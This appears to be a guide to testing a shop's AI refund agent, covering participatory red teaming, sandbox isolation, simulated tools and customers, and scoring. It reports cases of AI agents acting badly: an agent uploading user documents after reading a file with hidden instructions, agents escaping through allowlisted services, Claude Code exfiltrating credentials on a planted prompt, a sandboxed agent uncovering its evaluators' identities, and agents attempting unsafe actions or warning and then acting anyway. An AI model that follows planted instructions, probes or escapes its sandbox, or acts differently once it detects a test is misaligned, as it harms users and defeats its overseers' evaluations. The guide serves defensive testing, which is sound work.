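Pay of $20 an hour is common in these studies. Students in the policy workshops received $220 for 11 hours. Liang and colleagues gave a $24 meal voucher for 90 minutes, or $16 an hour. Cash is more useful to most people than a voucher. The shop should cover travel and interpreters separately. Anyone who stops early should still receive the full amount, so that they don't put up with distress in order to be paid.

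Red teaming can distress testers, because they have to read whatever output they provoke. All 15 practitioners in *Organization Matters* had handled harmful AI output. NIST's ARIA program reduced this exposure by using harmless stand-ins. It told red teamers that plot spoilers represented private or dangerous information, so they could test whether an application keeps a secret without reading harmful material. The results are less direct evidence of how the application would handle real private or dangerous information, because one that withholds spoilers may still reveal a customer's address.

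Some tests need upsetting material that has no harmless substitute, such as threats or messages from a customer in despair. If the shop wants to know how the agent answers these, it should describe the content in advance, let people choose which kinds they will read, and have someone available to talk to afterwards. Staff who need their manager's approval may find it hard to refuse, so they should give their answer to someone other than their manager.

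### Turning a finding into a requirement

A developer can do little with the comment that the agent "felt evasive" until the team establishes what happened, and two readers may disagree about that. In the study by Liang and colleagues, one researcher sorted 612 quotations from participants into categories. A second researcher checked 103 of them and initially disagreed about 19. The shop should therefore have two people read each transcript, at least one of them from customer service.

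Suppose that in a wizard session a customer reads "your refund has been processed", doesn't see the money in her bank account that evening and writes again. The team learns that she expected the money at once. It might then require the agent to always give the amount and the expected date, and never to report a refund as paid until the payment service has confirmed it. For the later sandbox, the team adds a case with an unconfirmed payment. Someone then has to be responsible for the change and show that the agent passes.

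Vague requirements make that last step harder. Annotators for NIST's ARIA had to decide whether applications had broken their rules. In the first round, before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times, "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. If the people who wrote the refund rule cannot agree on whether a transcript breaks it, they should rewrite the rule before they test the agent again.

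Participants can help set priorities. For *AMINA* (2026), a project on an AI assistant for nonprofits that serve immigrants, researchers drew broad goals from interviews and then held a design session to turn them into specific features. In *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis*, Sun et al. (2026) let people use a research tool in their own work for a week. Two groups of four then sorted the problems they had encountered into must-haves and nice-to-haves in a 90-minute workshop. A week of use can reveal annoyances that nobody notices in an hour. In a vote, though, the only blind participant among eight could lose seven to one. The shop should treat anything that prevents a group from getting refunds as a must-have, whatever the vote.

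### Participation without power

The shop could do all of this and still ignore what it heard. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call such exercises "participation-washing". They argue that companies usually consult people briefly and keep every decision for themselves, so a workshop can be just for show. Growth makes this worse because companies want a product to spread to new places without new costs, including the cost of consultation, so the people in those places get no say. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a product made under such pressures can be truly just. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) similarly argues that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater".

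If a customer discovers that the agent refuses refunds on gifts, fixing that fault helps people even if the shop held the session only for good publicity. This justifies holding the session, but it does not entitle the shop to say that customers approved the product. An honest shop would say that eight customers tried the product, and would list what they found and what the shop changed.

Kennedy and colleagues propose involving a public body in red teaming, which they say makes it serve the public interest and gives smaller companies testers they could not otherwise afford. Their own second exercise suggests that a public partner can withhold results just as a company can. In October 2024, high scorers from the ARIA pilot attacked products from four AI developers at a security conference, with an unnamed US government partner. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept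 a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues later described how the exercise worked but did not list the weaknesses.

A better answer is to give participants specific powers in writing before the first session. They could have the right to publish their own account after the shop has had, say, 90 days to fix the problems, and a representative could vote on the launch. Sloane and colleagues ask for consent, compensation and long-term relationships, so the same people should return when the agent starts handling real money. In *Participatory, not Punitive*, two student research assistants led the workshops, which gave students control of the discussion, but the students could only make recommendations to the university.

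Such powers may delay a launch, and they exist partly for that purpose. They also do not transfer with the product. If the shop sold its agent to a pharmacy, the sessions would have to start again because the pharmacy's customers would have different problems.

### Opening the sandbox to outsiders

Outsiders with the right tools can also test a product without being invited. Inspect, the British institute's harness, is open source, so a consumer group can run serious tests without writing its own software, though it still needs access to the product. In ARIA, developers gave NIST access through a programming interface and testers worked in NIST's environment, so the developers didn't have to hand over their models. The shop could do something similar by giving outside testers accounts in a sandbox full of invented orders.

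Testers can also misuse their accounts. A tester might run up the shop's model fees, plant a hostile message that another tester's agent later reads, or try a trick on the live shop after it works in the sandbox. Separate copies of the sandbox, spending caps and accounts that expire reduce these risks. Vetting testers also helps, but it narrows the group. The cancer institute's event admitted people for their expertise and the conference exercise chose them by their scores, so neither was likely to include an ordinary customer who finds the website confusing.

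Publishing tests can also make them less reliable. Greenberg and colleagues warn that models may encounter test material during training, which inflates their scores. NIST printed its scripted prompts in the pilot report, including a request for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Anyone can now repeat that test, but later models may have trained on it.

A sensible compromise for the refund agent is to publish the harness, the scoring rules and some sample cases, but keep a second set of cases private and replace them regularly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a private set is fair, so the shop should let an independent reviewer inspect it in confidence. Red teamers who invent their attacks during the session depend less on secrecy, because their exact words are new to every model until somebody publishes the transcripts.

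## Isolating the system from computers, networks and accounts

Once the shop moves from role-plays to a model with working tools, its sandbox needs isolation. UK AISI divides isolation into three axes: tooling (what the model may call), host (what protects the machine where its commands run) and network (what those commands can reach). The team has to check all three, because strict isolation on one axis does not make up for a gap in another. An agent on a well-protected machine can still write to real customers if it has a working email tool.

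### What the model may call

The first limit on a model is its list of tools. The refund agent needs five: look up an order, track a parcel, send an email, request a refund, and pass a case to a member of staff. None of them runs code. Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. A model with a shell can do whatever the machine allows, so the host and network need much stronger isolation. The shop should think hard before adding a shell, even for a task as harmless as opening attachments.

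Inspect, UK AISI's test harness, sends the model's commands into the sandbox from outside. According to UK AISI, nothing therefore happens inside unless Inspect starts it, and testers can easily swap features and permissions. UK AISI is also considering the risk that agents may in future attack Inspect's code from inside a sandbox, so the machine that runs Inspect should hold nothing else of value.

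UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, explains that a tool's own code runs in the harness's process, and only the work that the tool explicitly hands over runs in the sandbox. Cutting off the sandbox's network therefore has no effect on Inspect's web search, or on a tool that the shop wrote. If a developer's refund tool called the payment company directly, the refund agent could pay out real money even though its sandbox had no network connection. The shop has to restrict the harness machine as carefully as the sandbox.

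An agent can also run entirely inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this design in the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The agent ran in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no program outside could exempt a command from the restrictions. However, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security.

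Keeping as much as possible outside the sandbox also helps with testing, because an agent cannot tamper with records it cannot reach. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), groups of agents share full control of a sandbox during training. The network rules and the log of every tool call are kept outside it, because an agent could replace any checking tool inside with a version that hides the agent's changes.

When an agent tries to break the isolation rules, such as by opening a network connection, the sandbox software should automatically refuse and record the request. Some teams instead let a person approve exceptions, and NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time. But Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated. A tester facing thousands of runs would probably do no better.

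### What protects the machine

Programs access files, memory and devices through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The methods in the table differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can access. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | How it separates | Cost in speed and effort | Risk it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The operating system denies an ordinary program certain files and connections | Very little delay; the rules differ between operating systems | A developer's own trials with trusted material |
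| Container | The program has its own view of files, processes and networks, but shares the host's kernel | Quick to start; a short configuration file | Ordinary tests, on a machine that holds nothing valuable |
| Container with its own kernel layer, such as gVisor | A layer of software handles most requests before they reach the host's kernel | Slows programs that make many such requests; some software will not run | Code that the agent writes; hostile inputs |
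| Small virtual machine, or microVM | A separate kernel, on a simulated computer with very few devices | A short boot; needs a host that supports virtualisation | Untrusted code in large numbers of runs |
| Full virtual machine | A separate kernel and a complete simulated computer | A full boot, more memory and hours of preparation | Tests of dangerous abilities; tests that need a whole desktop |
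| Physically separate network | No link to any other network | Staff carry software in and results out; the model must run on site | Tests in which any outside connection would be unacceptable |

The order is only approximate, since a strict process sandbox can be harder to get around than a carelessly configured container. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's own computer, where the agent can write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default. Anthropic says this reduced permission requests by 84%. Inspect also offers a "local" option, which provides no sandbox.

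Most teams will start with containers, but agents can exploit misconfigured ones. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced a benchmark to measure this ability. AISI also warns testers not to rely on a limited user account inside even a well-configured container, because a capable model may gain full control there. Inspect checks that Docker, its default container software, has the features Inspect needs, but the team has to make sure that security updates are installed.

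A separate kernel removes much of this worry, and NVIDIA recommends one, whether from a microVM or a full virtual machine. Docker, best known for containers, uses microVMs for its own agent product, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains. Each coding agent has its own Linux kernel and cannot see the host's processes or files outside its defined boundary.

UK AISI has three plugins for Inspect. The Docker plugin is the easiest to start with and can run several containers together, such as an agent's machine and a mail server. The Kubernetes plugin suits more complex environments and starts and stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists further options, including virtual machines rented from Amazon. The institute expects senior managers and technical leads to choose between these options case by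 case.

Docker is enough for the shop. By default, Inspect runs up to two Docker sandboxes at once for each processor, so a machine with eight processors could run 16. If each run took two minutes, 1,000 scripted requests would take about two hours.

A virtual machine takes longer to prepare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gave an agent a virtual Mac and asked it to take an iPhone app through Apple's submission process. Setting up the machine, the logs and the accounts took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees. The researchers also did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up. That much preparation is easier to justify for a team that will reuse the set-up for months than for one developer running a single test.

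A physically separate network is rarely practical for a commercial product. Inspect can work on a machine with no connection if the team loads the containers and tools beforehand. But the refund agent's model runs on its provider's servers, so the shop cannot test it without a connection.

### What the sandbox can reach

A sandbox should have no outside connection unless someone has written down why the test needs one. By default, Inspect generates a configuration that turns off the container's network. UK AISI warns that if the team supplies its own configuration, it completely replaces the generated one, including the line that disables the network. Docker then allows internet connections by default. A developer who only wanted to add a fake mail server could therefore connect the sandbox to the internet without noticing. Docker also offers an internal network, which would let the refund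 agent's simulated mailbox, order database and payment service reach each other but nothing else.

When a test needs an outside service, the team puts that service on an allowlist and blocks everything else. Data can still leak through an allowed service. Anthropic let Claude Cowork contact Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's documents to another customer's Anthropic account. The filter checked only the destination, which was on the list, so it let the documents through. Anthropic now treats allowing a service as allowing everything that service can do. Its repaired filter accepts only requests that carry the session's own access token.

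An agent can also escape through a flaw in a permitted service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agent reached the internet through a vulnerable package service on its allowlist. Every service on the list is therefore part of the boundary. The team should find out what each service can do, block everything the test doesn't need, and keep the service's software up to date. They should leave a service off the list if nobody is willing to do this work for it.

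All network traffic has to pass through a filter whose settings the agent can't change. Some set-ups only configure programs to use the filter, and a program can bypass it by ignoring that configuration. Avalon-M1 sets the same limits in both the filter and the Kubernetes network rules.

### Credentials, leftovers and extra layers

An agent cannot leak credentials it has no access to. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic says the safeguards in its model depend on what the user intends, and here the instruction came from the user. Only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

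Keys also reach agents by accident. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives the example of an agent that reads a stored password file to save a step while setting up a GitHub login. An agent can also inherit keys from the settings of the program that launched it. Starting with an empty environment and adding what the test needs is safer than copying a developer's laptop and trying to remove every secret.

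If a test requires a real account, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the account's key to each permitted request, so the agent receives only a dummy key. The agent can also be given a temporary key that works for one task and then expires. Claude Cowork's virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. The token in the PocketOS accident had no such narrow limits.

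Each run should also have a fresh machine. *SeClaw* (2026), a system for testing the security of agents, creates a new container for every run, records its final state and then destroys it. Without a fresh machine, a hostile email from one run of the refund agent could stay in the mailbox and mislead the agent in the next run. The team would count two failures, although the second came from the first. Anthropic expects leftover instructions to become a bigger problem as agents keep more memory between sessions.

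Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each test case and removes it afterwards. However, an interrupted run can leave containers behind, which the team has to delete with a separate command. Shared folders can carry changes from one run to the next. An agent that can write to a folder on the host might edit the file that sets the permissions for later runs. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders by default, and testers can copy files into the sandbox instead.

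Fresh containers can also differ between runs. Docker builds each one from an image, a stored template, and the usual name for an image can later point to a newer version. UK AISI suggests using the image's exact fingerprint instead. This keeps runs comparable, but somebody has to bring in security updates by hand.

Any of these measures can fail, so a sandbox needs several. Across Anthropic's products, the allowlist filter the company wrote itself failed, while the widely used isolation software did not. A small technical team should therefore write as little of its own isolation code as possible.

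Layers also help more when they do not share a weakness. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, two of which would still work if the agent took complete control inside the machine. *Airlock* (2026) assumes that the agent has already escaped its inner sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine. Even this design does not claim to stop the agent from misusing outside services it has permission to use, so a short allowlist is still necessary however many layers there are.

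Strong isolation can hide an agent's activity from testers. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not see what Claude was doing. Claude was running in a virtual machine, which blocked the software's view. Anthropic lets administrators collect the logs afterwards, but admits that this does not equal live monitoring. In a test, the harness avoids much of the problem because every tool call passes through it. However, a command that sets off a long chain of effects inside the sandbox needs its own monitor.

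### What an agent can learn from inside

Isolation controls what an agent can do, but the agent may still work out where it is. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. The institute at first blocked all outside access except through internal proxies to language models, then asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

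The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network settings and in security certificates. It inferred a staff member's full name from a username in the container's network settings, and identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. It requested a list of available models from a proxy and received over a thousand names, from which it reconstructed an accurate history of the institute's research. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

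The study shows that blocking the network still leaves a lot of information within the agent's reach. The researchers had told the agent to look for it, so the study does not show how often agents do this unprompted. An agent that knows its tester's name could reveal it to an outside service. It may also behave differently once it recognises a test, which would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour in live use.

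Some of the traces depend on the isolation method. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared what several products revealed about the computer underneath. One based on ordinary containers leaked ten details, including disk serial numbers, which permanently identify a particular machine. gVisor leaked two, and a microVM product called Arrakis leaked only the processor's model name, which a settings change would hide. The container's leaks are harder to fix because they result from sharing a kernel.

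To remove such traces, the shop can:

- Replace staff usernames, computer names and internal domains with neutral ones.
- Issue certificates for the sandbox that do not name the company's test systems.
- Give the agent dummy keys and addresses, and make each proxy answer only the requests the test needs.
- Use a separate kernel where hardware details matter.
- Ask a second agent to search the finished sandbox for clues, then repeat the search after every repair.

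UK AISI points out that if everything is removed, the agent may infer from the empty environment that it is in a test. Replacing a revealing name is better than deleting it, so the mail server could have an ordinary shop's name. The refund agent has no shell and cannot inspect its own machine, so it cannot do most of what OpenClaw did. It still reads whatever its tools return, and an error message containing a developer's name or the words "payment stub" would reveal the test.

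### Grading a sandbox layer by layer

Teams that say their agent runs in a sandbox can mean very different things. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, compares sandboxes across seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, the file boundary, the network boundary, credentials, control over actions, and records of what happened. It scores each layer from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity, meaning how finely the operator can adjust it. A separate label shows which systems the sandbox runs on.

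A strength of 0 means no protection. At 1, the agent's program can ignore the restriction. At 2, separate software enforces it, but an operator can change the settings. At 3, the kernel enforces it and nobody can weaken it during the session. A 4 means the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a machine has no network device. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a fuller version of the scoring rules, rates compute isolation at 2 for a plain container, 3 for gVisor and 4 for a microVM.

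The scores for E2B, a commercial sandbox service, show why a single grade would mislead. It scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read any keys in its settings. Under the fuller rules, data theft counts as "addressed" only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so E2B only partly meets this standard. According to georgebuilds, the most common set-up combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed keys, and gives a false sense of security.

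The taxonomy also lets a team combine products by taking the higher score at each layer, which can overstate the protection. If one product filters web traffic strictly but email leaves by another route, the filter's high score does not apply to the email. The team needs to check that the stronger control covers every route.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, praises the strength scale but criticizes the taxonomy for having no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop, and for not scoring how quickly a warning reaches a person. Nearly all the taxonomy's product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The first version covers 26 products and is still awaiting community review. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist, and a team should not treat its scores as measurements.

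### A specification for the refund agent

The shop can run its tests on two rented virtual machines, in a cloud account that it uses for nothing else. One runs the harness and the agent's scaffold, and the other runs the simulated shop in Docker containers. Each of the five tools passes its work to the simulated shop and never contacts a service directly. The table applies the taxonomy to this design, with provisional scores for strength.

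| Layer | Specification | Strength | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | New containers for each run, on a virtual machine apart from the shop's systems | 4 between the test and the shop; 2 between runs | Runs at the same time share a kernel |
| Resource limits | One processor and half a gigabyte of memory per container; ten minutes per run | 3 | Model fees, which need their own cap |
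| File boundary | Invented files, copied in for each run; no shared folders | 4 | Real data that somebody copies in by mistake |
| Network boundary | The simulated shop has an internal network only; an outside firewall lets the harness reach the model provider and the simulated shop | 3 | The provider receives every test message |
| Credentials | Invented keys for the simulated services; the model key stays with the harness and expires after the test | 4 | A live key left in a tool's code |
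| Control over actions | Five tools and no shell; the harness refuses any other call | 2 | Wrong refunds, which the test has to allow |
| Records | The harness logs every call and sends a copy to storage that it cannot edit | 2 | Warnings that nobody reads in time |

The low score for control over actions is deliberate. A stricter sandbox could block every suspicious refund, but then the shop would not learn which wrong refunds the agent tries to make. The team can allow these refunds because the payments go to a stub.

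The scores apply only to the design, so someone still has to verify the finished sandbox before the first run. Singh and colleagues accept a claim of containment only if a record shows that the relevant control was active during the test. The shop should therefore keep the fingerprint of each container image, the network diagram and the security settings with its results.

If the shop later lets the agent run code, for example to read spreadsheets that customers attach, each run should use gVisor or its own microVM. If the shop tests a model with the developer's filters switched off, it should use a full virtual machine for each run.

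## Building a world in which the consequences are simulated

Once the shop has isolated its refund agent, the agent's five tools no longer reach the outside world, but they still have to return believable results. When the agent requests a refund, it needs an answer before it can take its next step. If it looks up the order a minute later, the order should show the refund. The sandbox therefore has to simulate the payment company, the courier, the order database and the customers.

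### Four ways to supply the outside world

Most sandboxes combine several of the methods in the table.

| Method | How it works | Cost | Repeatability | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stub | Ordinary code returns a prepared reply and records the request | A few hours per tool; almost nothing per run | Exact | Replies that ignore earlier actions; vague error messages |
| Working copy of software, with invented data | The software changes its own database, as it would in live use | Much manual work at the start; little per run | Exact, if testers reset the data and the clock | Missing rules; unnaturally tidy records |
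| Language model that plays the tools | The model reads a description of each tool and makes up its replies | Little work at the start; a model fee per call | Replies vary between runs | Changes that the model forgets or invents |
| Language model that plays the users | The model receives a character and a goal, and writes the customer's messages | One written scenario per case; a model fee per conversation | Wording varies between runs | Customers who agree too easily or stray from their instructions |

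Fixed stubs suit services whose answers don't depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as the courier's tracking page. They are a poor choice for payments. If a stub accepts a refund but the order still shows $0 refunded, a sensible agent might try again, and the team would blame the agent for a double refund that the stub caused.

A stub also needs realistic error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded stand-ins for 14 tools of the workplace app Lark with the real tools, using 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. Stand-ins based on the documentation alone returned generic errors where the real server sent specific codes. Stand-ins that also drew on records of the real tools' behavior scored roughly three times as high on two measures of how similar their replies were to the real ones. An agent chooses its next step partly based on the error it receives, so the shop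 should collect real error replies from the payment company's test mode before it writes the stub.

Working copies, such as WebArena's self-hosted websites, let agents take actions that depend on earlier ones. ToolSandbox tests agents in a fixed, working environment and gives detailed feedback on how the environment's state changes, according to *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its tools are ordinary Python functions, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that offline copies avoid the cost and delay of calling real tools but usually take substantial manual effort to build.

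The shop can save some of this effort by installing a second copy of its own order software and filling it with invented orders. It should first check what the software does automatically, such as emailing receipts or notifying the warehouse. The sandbox's internal network would block these messages, but the software might then freeze while it waits for a reply.

A language model can simulate a tool that nobody has programmed. ToolEmu used this approach in 2023 and, according to Yao and colleagues, was meant to expose the safety risks of agents that use tools incorrectly. Anthropic's simulated attacks on infrastructure are a more recent example. Someone has to examine each failure in such a sandbox, because the agent may have reacted sensibly to a reply that no real tool would give.

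To make these replies more reliable, *SynthTools* (2025) has the model check whether the agent's call is valid and consistent before writing a reply. Another model screens out tool descriptions that tend to produce errors.

Liu and colleagues measured how accurately models can simulate tools. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stored data of a simulated system, one tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five.

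The replies often looked correct even when the models got the data wrong. For calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of these cases. In a refund test, the agent might read that its payment had succeeded while the order and the shop's balance were wrong, and a tester who read only the transcript would also miss the error.

The models ran without reasoning, and the scoring required an exact match even for clock times they could not have predicted. Newer models, or the same ones with reasoning, may do better. But these models could read each tool's code, whereas testers usually have a model simulate a tool because they don't have its code.

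Some simulated replies don't need to be accurate. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains agents with one small model that simulates both the tools and the user. It argues that when an agent is learning to look up the weather, the correct temperature in Seattle matters less than whether the agent asks about the right city and date and reads the answer properly. The same is true of a parcel's location, but refund amounts need to be accurate because the agent's later decisions depend on them.

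For the refund agent, ordinary code should therefore keep track of every sum, date and order status. The order database can be a working copy, the payment service can be a stub that updates that copy, and the courier can be a stub that returns fixed responses. A language model should write the customers' messages and nothing else.

### Customers played by a model

In τ-bench, each simulated customer receives a short description that the agent never sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The model simulating the customer sees its conversation with the agent but not the agent's tool calls. It phrases the request differently in each run, but the description allows only one correct outcome, so software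 can score every run.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that each task cost $0.23 for the simulated customer and $0.38 for the agent. At those prices, 1,000 conversations would cost the shop about $610. Nearly all of the agent's cost came from text it had to read, mainly the shop's rules and the tool descriptions, so shorter rules would make tests cheaper.

The team has to control what the simulated customer knows. A customer who knew the shop's refund rules could accidentally correct the agent's mistakes. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated client whose instructions contain only the facts it may discuss, so it cannot leak anything else. The refund agent's customers should know what they bought and what went wrong, but not how much the shop owes them.

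Simulated customers can also be too trusting. In one τ-bench conversation, the agent recommended a lamp and the customer accepted it without checking whether it had the features she wanted. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers vary in skill too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that model-played users are unreliable substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests the substitution by having real people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and scoring. The shop should at least have service staff read some simulated conversations and mark anything no customer would write.

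Scores on τ-bench have risen a lot since 2024, when the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task eight times in a row was below 25%. Yao and colleagues worked at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and has since extended the benchmark. In τ²-bench, released in June 2025, customers also have tools. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that both sides can change the simulated world, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a step.

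Sierra released τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. *𝜏³-Bench* reports that text agents with reasoning score about 85% on the customer-service tasks it reuses for voice tests, so these tasks now leave little room to distinguish the best models. Voice agents still do worse, but their best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*.

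The new version also includes a harder test, a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. When the test launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. In a later update that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra says there are about 63 percentage points left to gain, which implies a best score near 37%. The refund agent's rules fit on a few pages, so the shop tasks are a closer comparison than the bank tasks.

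In September 2026, Shi and colleagues used simulated customers to test how well coding agents could build a customer-service agent from a business's documents. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, while reference agents built by experts passed 82.2%. The same model might do much better if it served customers itself, but a shop should not yet assume that a coding agent can build its refund agent unaided.

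### One refund, step by step

Suppose an invented customer, Nora Pell, writes that her $60 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The shop's rules entitle her to a full refund. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the reason. The harness confirms that the refund tool is one of the five permitted tools and passes the call to the payment stub.

The stub applies the same $200 limit as the real payment service, so it accepts the $60 request and returns a reference number and an expected payment date. It also adds a line to the ledger of intended effects, which lists everything the agent's actions would have done outside the sandbox if its tools had been real. The line gives the time, the request, the reply and the intended effect, a transfer of $60 from the shop's account to Nora Pell's card.

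The stub then updates the simulated shop, raising the order's refunded amount from $0 to $60 and lowering the shop's balance by $60. The agent emails the customer the amount and the date. A simulated mailbox stores the message, and the ledger gains a second line.

When the conversation ends, the harness compares the simulated shop with the outcome that the team wrote down beforehand, which is one refund of $60 and no other change. It also checks the email for the amount and the date. Yao and colleagues combine two such checks in one score:

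r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Each is otherwise 0. An agent that pays Nora Pell correctly but never tells her the amount therefore scores 0. In τ-bench, software searches the messages for exact text, such as "54.04". This is fast and consistent, but an email that promised the right amount in cash would pass. Shi and colleagues instead have language models judge the messages against written criteria.

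The same refund is a harder test if the payment service issues it but times out before confirming. The table shows the ledger for an agent that repeats its request without first checking the order.

| Line | Agent's action | Reply | Intended effect | Refunded on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request a refund of $60 | No answer before the time limit | $60 leaves the shop's account | $60 |
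| 2 | Request a refund of $60 | Accepted | Another $60 leaves the account | $120 |
| 3 | Email: "We have refunded $60" | Stored in the simulated mailbox | The customer reads the wrong total | $120 |

The final database shows $120 where the team expected $60, so the agent scores 0. If the agent had looked up the order after line 1, it would have seen that the payment had already gone through. The developers can also use the ledger to find where the run went wrong, which they couldn't do from the final total alone.

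### Scoring the attempt

Since nothing real can happen in the sandbox, the absence of damage is no evidence that the agent behaved well. Some bad actions don't even change the simulated world. Suppose a fraudster persuades the agent to request a $350 refund, and the stub refuses because the limit is $200. If the correct outcome was no refund, the final database matches it and r_action is 1. Emailing one customer's address to another also leaves every order unchanged.

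Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 and still break the rules, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. The shop can add a third factor to their formula:

r = r_action × r_output × r_attempt

The team sets r_attempt to 0 if the ledger contains an attempt that the scenario forbids. It should write the list of forbidden attempts before the run, because not every refused call is a fault. If nobody told the agent about the $200 limit, it might reasonably request $250, read the refusal and pass the case to staff. The team should report the number of forbidden attempts separately, since a combined score wouldn't show whether the agent was dangerous or merely forgot to mention a date.

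What counts as a fault also depends on the claim. If the payment service in the kettle example rejected the duplicate, the run would support a claim that the shop won't overpay, but not a claim that the agent checks before retrying.

OpenSkillRisk shows how much testers can learn from an agent's attempts. It contains 263 risky add-on packages from public marketplaces, each paired with a harmless request that leads the agent to use the package. A language model judges from the stubs' records whether the agent tried something unsafe. Among 15 combinations of agent software and model, the safest tried something unsafe in 17% of cases and the least safe in 53%. None of these attempts could cause damage outside the sandbox, so a test that looked only for such damage would have missed them all.

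Some of the packages are plainly malicious, while others are dangerous only if the user hasn't authorised what they do. On average, agents acted unsafely in 22% of the plainly malicious cases and 36% of those that depended on authorisation. A refund agent will mostly face the second kind, because a refund is an ordinary action that is wrong only when the shop doesn't owe the money.

The records also show whether an agent warned anyone. In 8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the risk but took the unsafe action anyway, or warned of it afterwards, so a tester who read only its messages might have judged it careful.

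### Inventing people, addresses and keys

Invented records have to agree with each other. A parcel cannot arrive before the customer ordered it, and a refund cannot go to a card she never used. Yao and colleagues designed the structure of their database by hand and wrote an example entry. GPT-4 then wrote a program to generate the rest, and they corrected its minor bugs. Using a program is better than asking a model to write 1,000 orders one by one, because the team can check the program's rules and run it again after a change.

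A program tends to produce tidy data, though. The shop should ask its service staff to add the oddities they see at work, such as two customers with the same name, an address in the wrong field, or an order paid for partly with a gift card. The staff should describe the type of problem and invent the details, so no real customer's record enters the sandbox.

An invented customer may share her name with a real person without harm, but her email address and phone number must not belong to anyone. Internet standards reserve example.com, example.net, example.org and every name ending in .test, .example or .invalid, so nobody can register them. A page exists at example.com, so .invalid is the safer choice for an address that must never work. American telephone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction.

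A name that merely sounds fictional offers no such protection. In one of the 2026 incidents, a fictional target shared its name with a real site. Reserved names have a drawback too, because an agent that sees a dozen customers at example.com may conclude that it is in a test. The shop can instead register an ordinary-looking domain, run no public service on it, and use it only inside the sandbox. It has to keep renewing the registration, or somebody else could buy the name.

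A model playing a customer can write a real company's address into a message. The harness should scan these messages for any domain or telephone number that is not on the team's list, and replace it before the agent reads it. If the scan misses one, the boundary should still block the connection.

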